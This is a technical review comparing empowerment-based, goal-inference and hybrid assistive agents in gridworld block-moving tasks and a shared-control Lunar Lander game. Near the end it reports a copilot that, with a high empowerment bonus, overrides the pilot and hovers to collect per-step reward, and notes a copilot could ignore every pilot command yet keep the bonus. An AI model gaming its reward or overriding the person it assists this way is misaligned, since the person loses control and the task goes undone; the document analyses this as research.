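# Empowerment, goal-inference and hybrid assistants compared in simulated tasks

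## The three kinds of assistant and how they are measured

An assistive agent, or assistant, is a robot or program that acts in the same environment as a person and tries to make that person's task easier. It may clear objects from a path, share the controls of a vehicle or play alongside someone in a cooperative game. The assistant usually does not know the person's goal. For example, a robot that operates a row of doors has to act before it knows which door an approaching person wants.

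Researchers have proposed two main kinds of assistant, and hybrids of the two. A goal-inference assistant estimates the person's goal from their actions and then works towards it. An empowerment assistant tries to widen what the person is able to do, without estimating their goal. A hybrid assistant uses information about both the person's likely goal and what they are able to do. Since 2020, several groups have compared these designs in small simulated tasks. Many of these tasks are gridworlds, in which an agent moves one cell at a time on a board of square cells.

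At each step of every task, the person and the assistant each pick an action, and these actions and the environment's current state determine its next state. The person has a goal that the assistant never observes. Each of the assistant's actions can move the person closer to that goal or further from it, and also changes which states the person can reach afterwards. For example, a block that the assistant pushes out of one doorway may end up blocking another.

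### Goal inference

A goal-inference assistant starts with a goal set, the list of goals it considers possible, and a probability for each. After every action a that the person takes in a state s, it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(g | a, s) = P(a | s, g) · P(g) / Σ P(a | s, g′) · P(g′)

Here P(g) is the probability of goal g before the action, and P(a | s, g) is the likelihood, which is how probable the action would be if g were the goal. The denominator sums over every goal g′ in the goal set, so the new probabilities add up to one. The result is the goal posterior, which is the starting point for the next update.

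Suppose there are two goals, A to the left and B to the right, and the assistant initially gives each a probability of 0.5. The person steps left. The assistant's model gives that step a likelihood of 0.9 if the goal is A and 0.1 if it is B, so the posterior for A is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. A second step left, with the same likelihoods, raises the odds from 9:1 to 81:1 and the posterior to about 0.99.

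The likelihoods usually come from a model of the person as noisily rational, meaning that they mostly pick actions that serve the goal but sometimes slip. A common version makes P(a | s, g) proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the value of the action for that goal and a higher β means the person errs less often. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out that this can go wrong if the model of the person is wrong or if the goal set doesn't contain the true goal.

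A wrong model of the person mostly makes the assistant overconfident. If a person wants A but steps towards it only 60% of the time, there is a 16% chance that their first two steps both go towards B. An assistant that assumes the person steps the right way 90% of the time would then be about 99% sure they want B. An assistant with the correct figure would be 69% sure, and might reasonably wait.

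A misspecified goal set does more lasting damage. If the person wants a goal C that lies just beyond B, their steps look like steps towards B, and the formula divides all the probability between A and B, the only goals on its list. Further observation doesn't help, because C's probability started at zero and multiplication keeps it at zero. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls several doors and settles on door B for a person who is heading for C.

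After updating its posterior, the assistant still has to choose an action. It can commit to the most probable goal, or it can weigh each outcome by its probability. Suppose an action would save one step if the goal is A and add twenty if it is B. At a posterior of 0.90 for A, the expected saving is 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1 steps, so an assistant that weighs outcomes does not act. At 0.99 it does. An assistant that commits to the most probable goal would have acted after the first step. "Goal inference" therefore covers designs that behave differently when the goal is uncertain.

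Reward inference is closely related to goal inference, but the assistant infers a whole reward function (a score for every state or action) from behaviour instead of picking one goal from a list. The designer doesn't have to write out the goals, though a reward model can be misspecified too.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the empowerment measure in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, as a general-purpose utility function for organisms and robots. They wanted a way for an agent to choose between situations when it had no particular task. Their examples included status among chimpanzees, money, and mobility in the board game Othello, meaning the number of moves open to a player. In their view, each of these lets one do many different things if one wants to.

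To turn this into a number, they borrowed the idea of a communication channel from information theory. The agent's sequence of actions is the message it sends, the world is the channel, and what the agent senses afterwards is the message received. In the notation of Du and colleagues, who use the final state of the world as the output, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A₁…A_T ; S_T | s)

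where A₁…A_T is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state at the end of it, and I is mutual information: the uncertainty about the final state before one knows the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows them. The maximum runs over all probability distributions on action sequences, which makes E(s) the capacity of the channel, in bits. It is a claim about what the actions could do. The maximising distribution exists only for the calculation, and nobody has to behave that way.

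In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable final states. Each action sequence leads to exactly one final state, so the mutual information between actions and final state equals the entropy (uncertainty) of the final state, which is largest when every reachable state is equally likely. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the field, gives this derivation. With noise, empowerment must be computed with an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which becomes impractical in large or continuous worlds. Later experiments therefore use substitutes, such as the variance of simulated final states or learned estimates.

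In Klyubin and colleagues' first example, an agent on an endless empty grid can step in four directions or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some routes and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the final state now includes where the box ended up.

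That last figure depends on what one counts as a state. When Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv left the box's position out of the agent's sensor, the pushable box made no difference. *Empowerment*, their other 2005 paper, makes the same point with the example of turning a page with either the left or the right hand. The two actions have one outcome if only the visible page counts, but two if the feeling in the hands counts as well. Anyone who builds an empowerment assistant has to choose what counts as a state, and the choice can change which actions look helpful.

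The assistant picks actions that raise the person's empowerment. For example, a person stands in the corner of a grid, with a block on each of the two neighbouring cells. The assistant can move the blocks, but the person cannot. At first the person can reach only the cell they stand on, so their empowerment over two moves is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the assistant moves one block a single cell further along the wall, the person can stay in the corner, step into the vacated cell, or go on from there to the cell diagonal to the corner. That makes three cells, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. With both blocks well out of the way, the person could reach six cells (2.58 bits), and from the middle of an empty grid they could reach thirteen (3.70 bits).

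The person gave no sign of a goal here, so a goal-inference assistant would also have had little evidence to use, unless it could see which way they were trying to push. The assistant could instead have moved the same block onto the diagonal cell. The person could then reach the corner, the vacated cell and the next cell along the wall, which is again three cells and 1.58 bits. If the person's goal is that next cell along the wall, moving the block to the diagonal opens the way to it, while the move the assistant made puts a block on it, yet both moves get the same empowerment score. An assistant with even a rough posterior over goals could tell the two moves apart.

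Empowerment can be much higher when a person has only useless options than when they can reach their goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case in which a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to act. A robot can either block every route to a goal and let the person flip seven switches that are irrelevant to all four goals, or freeze the switches and let the person reach any goal they like. If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the goals are reachable instead, the histories differ only in which goal the person reaches and when, or whether they reach one at all, which gives thirteen histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that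 maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person reaches no goal.

These figures use a version of empowerment that counts whole histories. Counting only final states, as the 2005 definition does, changes them to 6 bits and 2.32 bits but keeps their order. The case is artificial, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random one-step situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so that no influence was wasted. Empowerment and a score based on goal attainment ranked these situations similarly but not identically, with a mean rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would be perfect agreement).

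Empowerment is a good proxy for helpfulness when most of what a person could do is something they might want to do, and a poor one otherwise. Salge and colleagues noted a simpler limitation in 2013, that an empowerment maximiser will not seek out a desired state if that state offers few options.

### Effective empowerment

Ordinary empowerment scores the best possible use of the person's actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces this with effective empowerment, which takes the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. In symbols it is the expected value of

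Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action at time t and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later, with near states more likely than distant ones. The discount factor γ, a number just below one, makes later terms in the sum count for less. There is no maximum over action distributions. The assistant can estimate the quantity from recordings of what the person does, but it does need to see the person's actions, which the 2024 paper lists as a main limitation.

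The two measures can differ widely in the half-opened corner, where the person's two moves can be treated as a single choice among three cells. If they pick each cell equally often, the information in that choice is 1.58 bits, the same as the empowerment. If they go to one cell nine times in ten and to another the tenth time, it is about 0.47 bits. If they always go to the same cell, it is zero, even though the other two are still open.

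Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, over a fixed time window, the information that real behaviour generates never exceeds empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over possible distributions of behaviour, including the real one. (The 2024 objective adds up many steps, so its raw values are not directly comparable with the empowerment of a single state.) They also point out that a person who pursues one known goal without ever varying generates no such information. The measure is above zero only if behaviour varies, either because the person makes mistakes or because they want different things on different occasions.

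Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants from the assistant. Effective empowerment does not count switches that nobody ever flips, which is an advantage over the best-case measure, but it also does not count a door that the person has not yet tried. It indirectly includes some information about goals, since what people do reflects what they want, although the assistant never explicitly represents a set of goals or a posterior over them.

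### Hybrids

A hybrid assistant uses both empowerment and some explicit information about the goal. It might add the two into one score, or rely on one until some condition is met and then switch to the other. The corner example shows the appeal of this approach, since empowerment justifies moving a block before there is any evidence about the goal, and a posterior helps to choose where to put it. Du and colleagues suggested hybrids as future work in 2020. It is difficult to decide how much weight each part should get, and a poor rule could produce an assistant with the faults of both.

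### From self-preservation to assistance

The 2005 papers were about an agent that raises its own empowerment, and about a decade passed before the idea was used to help someone else. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton built a computer-controlled companion for a simple dungeon game. It maximised a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), the companion's influence on what the player senses (0.3) and the companion's own empowerment (0.2). A dead player has zero empowerment, so the companion had an incentive to shoot an attacking enemy or step into the line of fire. The evaluation was qualitative. They looked at whether sensible behaviour emerged in purpose-built scenarios and did not compare the companion with another design.

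Guckelsberger and colleagues describe earlier game helpers that modelled the player's goals explicitly. One, by Nguyen and colleagues, helped to hunt ghosts in a maze and used Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the player's intentions. Guckelsberger and colleagues objected that such helpers need a utility function in advance, which is a problem in games whose rules and levels keep changing.

In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the assistance game under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. As Du and colleagues summarise it, a person and a robot work together to maximise a shared reward, but only the person knows its parameters. This framework gave inference-based assistance a standard formal statement. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adopts its notation for a human and a robot in one environment but omits the inference.

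Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed empowerment as a general guide for robots around people, in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional rules about protecting humans, obeying them and staying intact. They treated these properties as secondary to the robot's main job, to be optimised once the job gets done. Later experiments gave empowerment a larger role, often relying on it alone to make the assistant helpful.

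### Success, steps and reward

The comparisons mostly report one of three numbers. The success rate is the share of trials in which the person reaches the goal before time runs out. Steps to goal is the average length of a trial. Reward is the task's own score, usually discounted for delay. In most cases the "person" is a human proxy, a program that stands in for a human.

These measures can rank the same two assistants in opposite orders. For example, an empowerment assistant might get the person to the goal in every trial, in five steps, while a goal-inference assistant does so in 80% of trials, in three steps. The empowerment assistant has the higher success rate, but the goal-inference assistant takes fewer steps. Which one earns more reward depends on the discount. If the goal loses 5% of its value with each step, the empowerment assistant leads by 0.77 to 0.69. If it loses 20% per step,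 the goal-inference assistant leads by 0.41 to 0.33.

A success rate with a generous time limit favors an assistant that is slow but never does anything irreversible, which tends to help empowerment assistants. Average step counts have the opposite bias, particularly when researchers drop the failed trials before averaging, as Du and colleagues did. The failed trials are probably the harder ones, so an assistant that fails them has its average calculated over an easier set. A fair comparison considers both success rate and step count.

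Rewards have no natural scale, so researchers compare each assistant with two reference assistants. One acts at random, and the other, an oracle, is told the true goal and shows roughly how well an assistant could do if it inferred goals perfectly. Random moves will eventually free a person trapped by blocks, but they mostly get in the way of someone who needs no help, so the random assistant is harder to beat when the person is trapped. A score below random still means that the assistant's policy was worse than having none.

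The oracle pursues a single goal. A goal-inference assistant with the right goal set behaves more like the oracle as its posterior sharpens. An empowerment assistant need not, because it spends effort on options that the person will not use in that trial. In a trial that ends at the first goal, that effort counts as waste, but it might help a person who changed their mind halfway.

Scoring a goal-inference assistant on how well it identifies the goal can miss whether the person achieves it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two interfaces that reveal exactly the same amount of information, 0.9 bits, about which of two goals a person is pursuing. One delivers the intended goal 90% of the time, while the other has its outcomes swapped and never delivers it.

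The usual measures don't record who did the work. Du and colleagues imagine a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person. Both count as success, and carrying may well take fewer steps. Success rates don't measure whether the person stays in charge, so if that is part of the case for empowerment, researchers have to ask people about it directly.

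## The first direct comparison, with movable blocks in a gridworld (2020)

Du and colleagues compared an empowerment assistant with goal-inference assistants in a simulation much like the corner example. A human proxy stands on a small board and tries to reach a goal cell. Some cells hold blocks that are too heavy for the proxy to move, but the assistant can move a block to any adjacent open cell. The assistant can see the blocks and the proxy, but not the goal. The proxy is greedy, meaning it always heads straight for the goal.

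Du and colleagues tried various starting positions and reported two in detail. In the corner scenario, the proxy starts in a randomly chosen corner, trapped by two blocks. In the centre scenario, it starts in the middle of the board with blocks on all four sides. They picked these two because help matters most to someone who is trapped, and because the centre of a grid has the highest empowerment and the corner the lowest. They ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the proxy had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

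The description of the 2020 experiment gives no board size, but the step counts fit a five-by-five board, the size that *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* shows for its later version. On such a board, the average distance to the other 24 cells is 4.17 steps from a corner and 2.5 steps from the centre. These are close to the 4.1 steps an oracle assistant took in the corner scenario and the 2.57 steps the best goal-inference assistant took in the centre scenario. The estimates below that depend on board size assume 25 cells, with the goal equally likely to be on any cell except the starting one.

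### The assistants

The empowerment assistant simulates 1,000 trajectories, counts the distinct final states of the person and the blocks, and takes the logarithm of that count. Its only assumption about the person's behaviour is that they can step into any free neighbouring cell. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* introduced this kind of estimate, called sparse sampling, as a faster approximation for deterministic worlds.

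A count of sampled states can be too low but never too high. A sample of 1,000 random trajectories will miss a particular state less than 1% of the time if each trajectory has a 0.5% chance of ending there, and 37% of the time if the chance is 0.1%. On a board this small, the error should be minor unless the trajectories are long.

Du and colleagues varied the goal-inference assistant's goal set in two ways. The large set contained every cell on the board, while the small set contained only two goals. They labelled each condition "known" if the set included the true goal and "unknown" if it did not.

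These four labels describe only three distinct conditions. The large set contains every cell, so it always includes the true goal. "Known" and "unknown" therefore mean the same thing for that set, and their results are identical. When an assistant with the large set fails, the cause is uncertainty among too many goals.

### The results

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
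|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, small set, known | 100% (96–100) | 4.35 | 100% (96–100) | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, small set, unknown | 92% (85–96) | 4.51 | 55% (45–64) | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, large set, known | 90% (83–94) | 4.35 | 50% (40–60) | 2.27 |
| Goal inference, large set, unknown | 90% (83–94) | 4.35 | 50% (40–60) | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% (96–100) | 5.24 | 100% (96–100) | 4.8 |

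The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson score intervals for 100 trials. The paper does not give these intervals. The oracle also succeeded in every corner trial.

Goal inference with a small, correct set was the best assistant that did not know the goal. It succeeded every time, as the empowerment assistant did, and saved 0.9 steps in the corner and 2.2 in the centre. The difference between its 4.35 steps in the corner and the oracle's 4.1 could be luck, because distances on this board vary enough that two averages over 100 random goals would typically differ by about a quarter of a step.

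With any other goal set, the empowerment assistant had the higher success rate. The gap in the centre is far too large to be due to chance. In the corner, the rates are closer, at 100% against 92% or 90%, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.007 even for the smaller gap. The intervals for the large set and the small wrong set overlap almost entirely, so these trials don't show whether a short list without the true goal is worse than a complete list that is too long.

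The intervals account only for the random choice of goals. The centre scenario has just 24 possible goals, so Du and colleagues could have removed most of that uncertainty by testing each one. More trials on the same board wouldn't show whether the result holds on a bigger board or with other arrangements of blocks.

The assistant with the large set has the lowest average step count in the table, 2.27, but it failed half of its trials, and the average leaves those out. If the goals were on average 2.5 steps from the centre, and the proxy took the shortest path whenever it succeeded, the goals in the failed trials were about 2.7 steps away. The assistant was therefore probably no faster than the one with the correct small set.

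The empowerment assistant is slower partly because it has no reason to open one side of the enclosure before another. In the centre scenario, most goals lie in two directions, for example up and to the right, and the proxy can use either exit. Goals directly above, below, left or right of the start have only one useful exit. An assistant that opened the four sides in random order would need 1.9 moves on average to open a useful one, compared with one move for an assistant that knew the goal. This difference explains about 0.9 of the 2.2 extra steps. The rest may come from blocks that the assistant moved into the proxy's path.

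### How goal inference gets stuck

In all the failures that Du and colleagues describe, the assistant is mistaken or unsure about the goal and moves a block onto it. The proxy walks to the cell next to the block, can't get any closer, and waits there. The waiting doesn't change the assistant's posterior, so the assistant leaves the block in place until the trial times out.

Being trapped at the start makes this more likely. A proxy with blocks on every side cannot move, so unless the assistant can detect attempted moves, it has to choose its first action without any evidence of the goal. In an open grid, the proxy would usually have taken a few steps before a block got in its way. Du and colleagues chose the trapped positions because help matters most there, but goal inference also has the least evidence there.

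The deadlock depends on treating waiting as uninformative, which goal inference doesn't require. A person who stops next to a block when they could have walked elsewhere probably wants something under it. Suppose an assistant with the large set considers all 24 goals equally likely when the proxy stops. If its model gives waiting a probability of 1 when the goal is under the block and 0.05 otherwise, a single wait raises the probability of the covered goal from 4% to 47%, and a second wait raises it to 95%. Goals directly behind the block might also explain the waiting, but the assistant should move the block in that case too.

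The 50% and 90% success rates for the large set are evidence against this inference rule more than against large goal sets. The small wrong set is a harder case because it doesn't include the covered goal. An assistant would need a hypothesis such as "none of these" and a sensible policy for when that hypothesis becomes likely. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment then would free the goal.

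It is less clear why the failures are so common in the centre. With 24 possible goals, two blocks placed at random would cover the actual goal 8% of the time, close to the failure rates of 8% and 10% in the corner. Four blocks would cover it 17% of the time, but goal inference failed in 45% and 50% of the centre trials.

One possible reason is that the assistant pushes blocks towards where the proxy is heading. To open the right-hand side, for example, it has to shift that block onto one of three cells, all also on the right. Another possible reason is that a greedy proxy may get stuck behind a block between it and the goal, whereas a person would walk around it. The paper describes only blocks that cover the goal, so it's hard to know how much of the failure rate comes from the proxy's limitations.

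### Why the empowerment assistant gets out

On the project page, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues explain that the empowerment assistant avoids the deadlock because blocking the person would lower their empowerment. Suppose the person is in the middle of the board, with a block covering the goal immediately to their right and the other blocks out of the way. If the assistant looks two of the person's moves ahead, the person can reach 11 cells. Moving the block one cell further right lets them reach 12, which raises their empowerment from 3.46 to 3.58 bits. The assistant moves the block without knowing that it covers the goal.

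This works only if the assistant doesn't look too far ahead. A block covers one cell wherever it is, so if the person has enough moves to cross the whole board, they can reach the same number of cells in any arrangement that doesn't wall part of the board off. These arrangements all get the same score, and the assistant then uncovers the goal only by chance, when it breaks a tie. The description of the experiment doesn't give the length of the simulated trajectories, so it's hard to predict whether the 100% success rate would hold with a different length.

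Ties can occur even with a two-move horizon. If the goal is in a corner of the board and the person is standing next to it along one wall, the covering block can move only along the other wall. The person can reach seven cells both before and after that move. A second move in the same direction would raise the count to eight, but an assistant that considers only its next move doesn't take this into account, so it would have to break the tie the right way. The assistant in the experiment evidently handled such cases somehow, since the project page reports 100% success across a variety of starting positions.

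### How much a failure has to cost

A simple way to combine success rates and step counts is to decide how many steps a failure is worth, and then to compare the average cost per trial. Let C be the cost of a failure. In the corner, goal inference with the small wrong set costs

0.92 × 4.51 + 0.08 × C

steps per trial, and the empowerment assistant costs 5.24. The two are equal when C is 13.6. In the centre, the same calculation is 0.55 × 3.3 + 0.45 × C = 4.8, which gives a C of 6.6. So the empowerment assistant is the better choice if a failure is at least as bad as about 14 steps in the corner or 7 in the centre. The thresholds for the large set are almost the same, at 13 and 7.

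These thresholds are low. A failed trial lasts 1,000 steps, and counting failures at that length, goal inference with the small wrong set averages 84 steps per trial in the corner and 452 in the centre. A real person wouldn't stand next to a block for that long, and might complain, point or pick another goal. But empowerment would still do better if each failure wasted only a few trips across the board.

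This comparison assumes that the list of goals is always wrong, but a designer usually hopes that it is mostly right. With a correct small set, goal inference never failed and was faster, so empowerment would not be preferable however heavily failures were penalized. The choice in practice depends on how often the true goal is missing from the list. The following table gives the share of trials in which it must be missing before the empowerment assistant does better overall than goal inference with a small set.

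| Cost of a failure, in steps | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 27% |
| 100 | 11% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.5% |

If a failure sets the person back 20 steps, they are better off with goal inference even when the list is wrong about a quarter of the time. If it sets them back by as many steps as the timeout, the list has to be right in about 99% of corner trials and more than 99% of centre trials. These numbers support Du and colleagues' recommendation to use their method where the risks of assisting with an incorrect goal are too high. They also support goal inference for tasks in which mistakes do little harm and the likely goals are easy to list, which I suspect describes many everyday tasks.

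### The reviewers' objections

All four anonymous reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, favoured accepting Du and colleagues' paper, but several wanted to know more about this experiment. One asked how the goal-inference baseline updates its probabilities. The paper says only that the assistant updates the likelihood of each goal based on the person's action, without giving the likelihood function or the rule by which the assistant uses its posterior to choose a move. This is a serious gap because the deadlock depends on how the baseline treats waiting. Another reviewer couldn't tell what role reinforcement learning played in the gridworld. The paper presents its general method as a reward for a learning agent, but doesn't explain whether the gridworld assistant learned anything or simply picked the move with the best score.

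The written reply to the reviewers answered neither question. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) did release the code, with a separate directory for the gridworld, so other researchers can check the details. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds that the baseline assumes access to a world model, meaning it knows how each move changes the board. The empowerment assistant needs similar knowledge to simulate its trajectories, so this assumption doesn't favour either assistant.

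The reviewers complained most often about the variance proxy, the easier-to-compute substitute for empowerment that the paper uses in its second experiment. Three wanted it compared with empowerment itself, and one of these suggested doing so in the gridworld. A fourth objected that the paper made claims about both measures as if they were one method.

In response, the team repeated the gridworld experiment with the variance proxy, and the success rate fell by 1%. In the failed cases, the assistant had blocked the goal, as the goal-inference assistants had done. The reply compares this 1% failure rate with 18% for goal inference. The 18% is probably an average across conditions, since no single condition in the results table has that failure rate and the three distinct goal-inference conditions average 18.8% across both scenarios. Such an average depends on which conditions are included,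 because the correct goal set never failed while others failed up to half the time. If the 1% was one failure in 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as 5%.

The reviewer who had suggested this test found the result convincing and raised their score. Another accepted the result for movement in two dimensions but still doubted that the substitute would work in more complex state spaces. A third wanted a more rigorous study of the approach and lowered their score slightly, but still argued for accepting the paper.

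That third reviewer also raised what seems to me the most important objection, that in both of the paper's environments, having more reachable states directly increases the chance of reaching the goal. In the gridworld, this is nearly true by definition. If the goal is equally likely to be on any cell, the chance that the person can reach it is the number of reachable cells divided by the number of possible goals. Empowerment also rises with the number of reachable cells, so the experiment tests it under conditions where it is almost certain to be useful.

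The reviewer asked for more challenging environments with hazards or obstacles. The reply conceded that empowerment alone is not a general solution, and gave the example of a goal inside a tunnel, which a person can reach only by giving up some empowerment.

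## Shared control of a lunar lander, 2018 to 2020

Du and colleagues' second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to land a small spacecraft between two flags without crashing. In the experiment, the player (the pilot) shared control with the assistant (the copilot), which received the pilot's commands and decided what the lander did. The game, the simulated pilots and the basic copilot come from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018).

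### The 2018 copilot

At each step, the pilot sets the steering to left, right or off and the main engine to on or off, which makes six possible actions. Each attempt at landing, called an episode, lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps per second. The flags are in a different place in each episode. The copilot observes the lander's position, speed and tilt, but not the flags, so the pilot's commands are its only evidence of where to land.

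Earlier shared-control methods mostly handled this by explicitly inferring the pilot's goal, which required a list of possible goals, a model of how the pilot behaves given each goal, and a model of how the vehicle moves. Reddy and colleagues wanted a copilot that needed none of these. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects after taking action a in state s. The copilot's neural network takes the lander's state and the pilot's current command as input and estimates this value for each of the six actions. The reward penalises speed and tilt throughout the flight, with a large bonus at the end for landing between the flags or a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen.

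This copilot can learn a form of implicit goal inference, without a goal set or a posterior. Its input includes the pilot's command, so it can learn in training that moving right tends to be rewarded when the pilot pushes right.

If the copilot always took the action with the highest value, the pilot would have no direct control. Reddy and colleagues argue that this would also make the commands less informative, because people steer by watching what their commands do. Their copilot therefore overrides a command only if its value falls too far below the best one. An action a is acceptable if

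Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) · (Q_max − Q_min)

where Q_max and Q_min are the highest and lowest of the six values, and α is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The copilot takes whichever acceptable action is most similar to the command, with steering and engine counting equally. At α = 0 the copilot does all the flying, and at α = 1 the pilot does.

For example, suppose the values run from −10 for the worst action to 10 for the best, and the pilot's command has a value of 2. The command is 12 points above the worst action, which is 60% of the range of 20. With α = 0.5, the command needs 50%, so the copilot carries it out. With α = 0.3, it needs 70%, so the copilot overrides it, perhaps keeping the steering and changing only the engine.

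The method helped simulated pilots with different weaknesses. The Laggy pilot can land but repeats its previous action 85% of the time. It landed in 15% of episodes and crashed in 75% on its own, but landed in 29% and crashed in 19% with a copilot. The Noisy pilot, which makes random mistakes, landed in 15% of episodes alone and 24% with a copilot. Without a pilot, the copilot landed only 3% of the time, as expected, because it can't see the flags.

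Twelve human players also landed more often and crashed less with the copilot than without it. They played a version with sturdier landing legs because the standard game was too hard. They found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in stabilising the lander.

Reddy and colleagues also tested explicit goal inference by replacing the raw command in the copilot's input with a Bayesian estimate of the landing site. This version did better with the Laggy pilot, although the size of the advantage depended on α. They concluded that designers should use Bayesian goal inference when they have an approximately correct model of the pilot.

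### The empowerment bonus

Du and colleagues gave their copilot a memory of the pilot's last 20 actions, which at 50 steps per second is less than half a second of flying. They then added a bonus to its reward:

R = R_original + c_emp · E_human

R_original is the task reward, which here depends on landing at the right site. E_human is the pilot's empowerment, and c_emp is the weight given to it.

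Counting distinct final states, as in the gridworld, doesn't work here. The lander's position is continuous, so almost every simulated flight ends somewhere slightly different and the count just equals the number of flights. More accurate methods were too slow for a copilot that learns while someone plays. Du and colleagues therefore used the variance proxy, which works as follows:

1. From the lander's current state, simulate ten flights with random actions.
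2. Record the lander's position at the end of each flight.
3. Compute the variance of these positions.
4. Multiply it by c_emp and add the result to the copilot's reward for that state.

If random actions scatter the lander widely, the controls have a large effect on where it goes. When a lander is about to hit the ground at speed, all ten flights end in nearly the same place, so the variance is low. The variance is higher for a slow lander with room beneath it. This is probably why the copilot with the bonus slowed the lander down, which Du and colleagues say gave the person more control.

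Du and colleagues checked the proxy against known empowerment values for a pendulum. Both measures peak when the pendulum is upright and are low when it has too little energy to swing over the top. In the gridworld, the proxy barely changed the success rate, but it made the person take more steps (8.79 instead of 5.24 in the corner, and 6.71 instead of 4.8 in the centre).

### Where variance differs from empowerment

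*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empowerment as the diversity of future states minus the unpredictability that remains once one knows the action. The variance proxy measures only the diversity, so it counts random noise as the person's influence.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper gave the example of a wheelchair that tries to empower its occupant. An occupant who uses a pedestrian crossing almost always reaches the other side, but jaywalking has many possible outcomes, so the proxy would favour jaywalking.

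The error can be large. Suppose a person in one place can choose to end up one metre to the left or one metre to the right. The variance is 1 and the empowerment is 1 bit. In another place, a gust of wind throws them two metres to the left or right, whatever they do. The variance is then 4, but the empowerment is zero.

If the noise were equally strong everywhere, it would add the same amount to every state's score and leave the ranking unchanged. Du and colleagues list the assumption of equal noise among the limitations of their method. It probably does little harm in Lunar Lander, where the physics hardly vary across the screen, but it would be a serious problem on a street.

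Variance also depends on how far apart the outcomes are, whereas empowerment in a deterministic world depends only on how many there are. Two outcomes 20 metres apart have a variance of 100 and give 1 bit of empowerment, while eleven outcomes spaced a metre apart have a variance of 10 and give 3.46 bits.

Random actions can also miss valuable options. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result and one a different result. The agent can choose between two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but an agent that picks actions at random conveys only about 0.08 bits. Ten random trials would miss the unusual action 90% of the time, and the variance would then be zero.

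The lander has only six actions, but the same problem arises with sequences of actions. A pilot can stop a fall with a long burn of the main engine. If half of the random actions switch the engine on, the chance of a burn lasting ten actions is 1 in 1,024, so ten simulated flights will almost never include one. The proxy could then treat a lander as doomed when a competent pilot would save it. Larger action spaces make this worse, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* names poor scaling to high-dimensional settings as the major limitation of earlier empowerment assistants.

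Taken literally, the published pseudocode mixes horizontal and vertical positions, because it flattens the ten final states into one list of numbers before taking the variance. Ten flights that all ended at a horizontal position of 0 and a height of 1 would then score 0.25 instead of zero, and the bonus would partly reward height. The pseudocode may just be imprecise, and readers can check it against the released code.

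A more basic problem for an assistant is that the proxy doesn't measure the pilot's own control. In the pseudocode, the random actions go directly to the lander without being filtered by the copilot, so the score reflects how strongly the lander responds to its controls, whoever is operating them. A copilot could ignore every command from the pilot and still collect the full bonus by keeping the lander manoeuvrable. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot's and copilot's empowerment is coupled because both control the same lander. Any incentive to respect the pilot's commands must come from elsewhere, such as the landing reward or the override rule. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) addressed this more directly, with penalties and budgets for the copilot's interventions.

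### Hovering

Du and colleagues tried values of c_emp from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. Higher values generally made the copilot do more to stabilize the lander. When c_emp was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

Hovering can earn more reward than landing because a landing is rewarded once and ends the episode, while a lander in the air earns the bonus at every step. Suppose a landing is worth 100, hovering earns b per step, and the copilot discounts future rewards by 1% per step. Hovering indefinitely is then worth b / 0.01 = 100b. This is better than landing immediately if b is greater than 1, which is 1% of the landing reward. The limit of 1,000 steps barely changes this result early in an episode, because rewards that distant are discounted to almost nothing.

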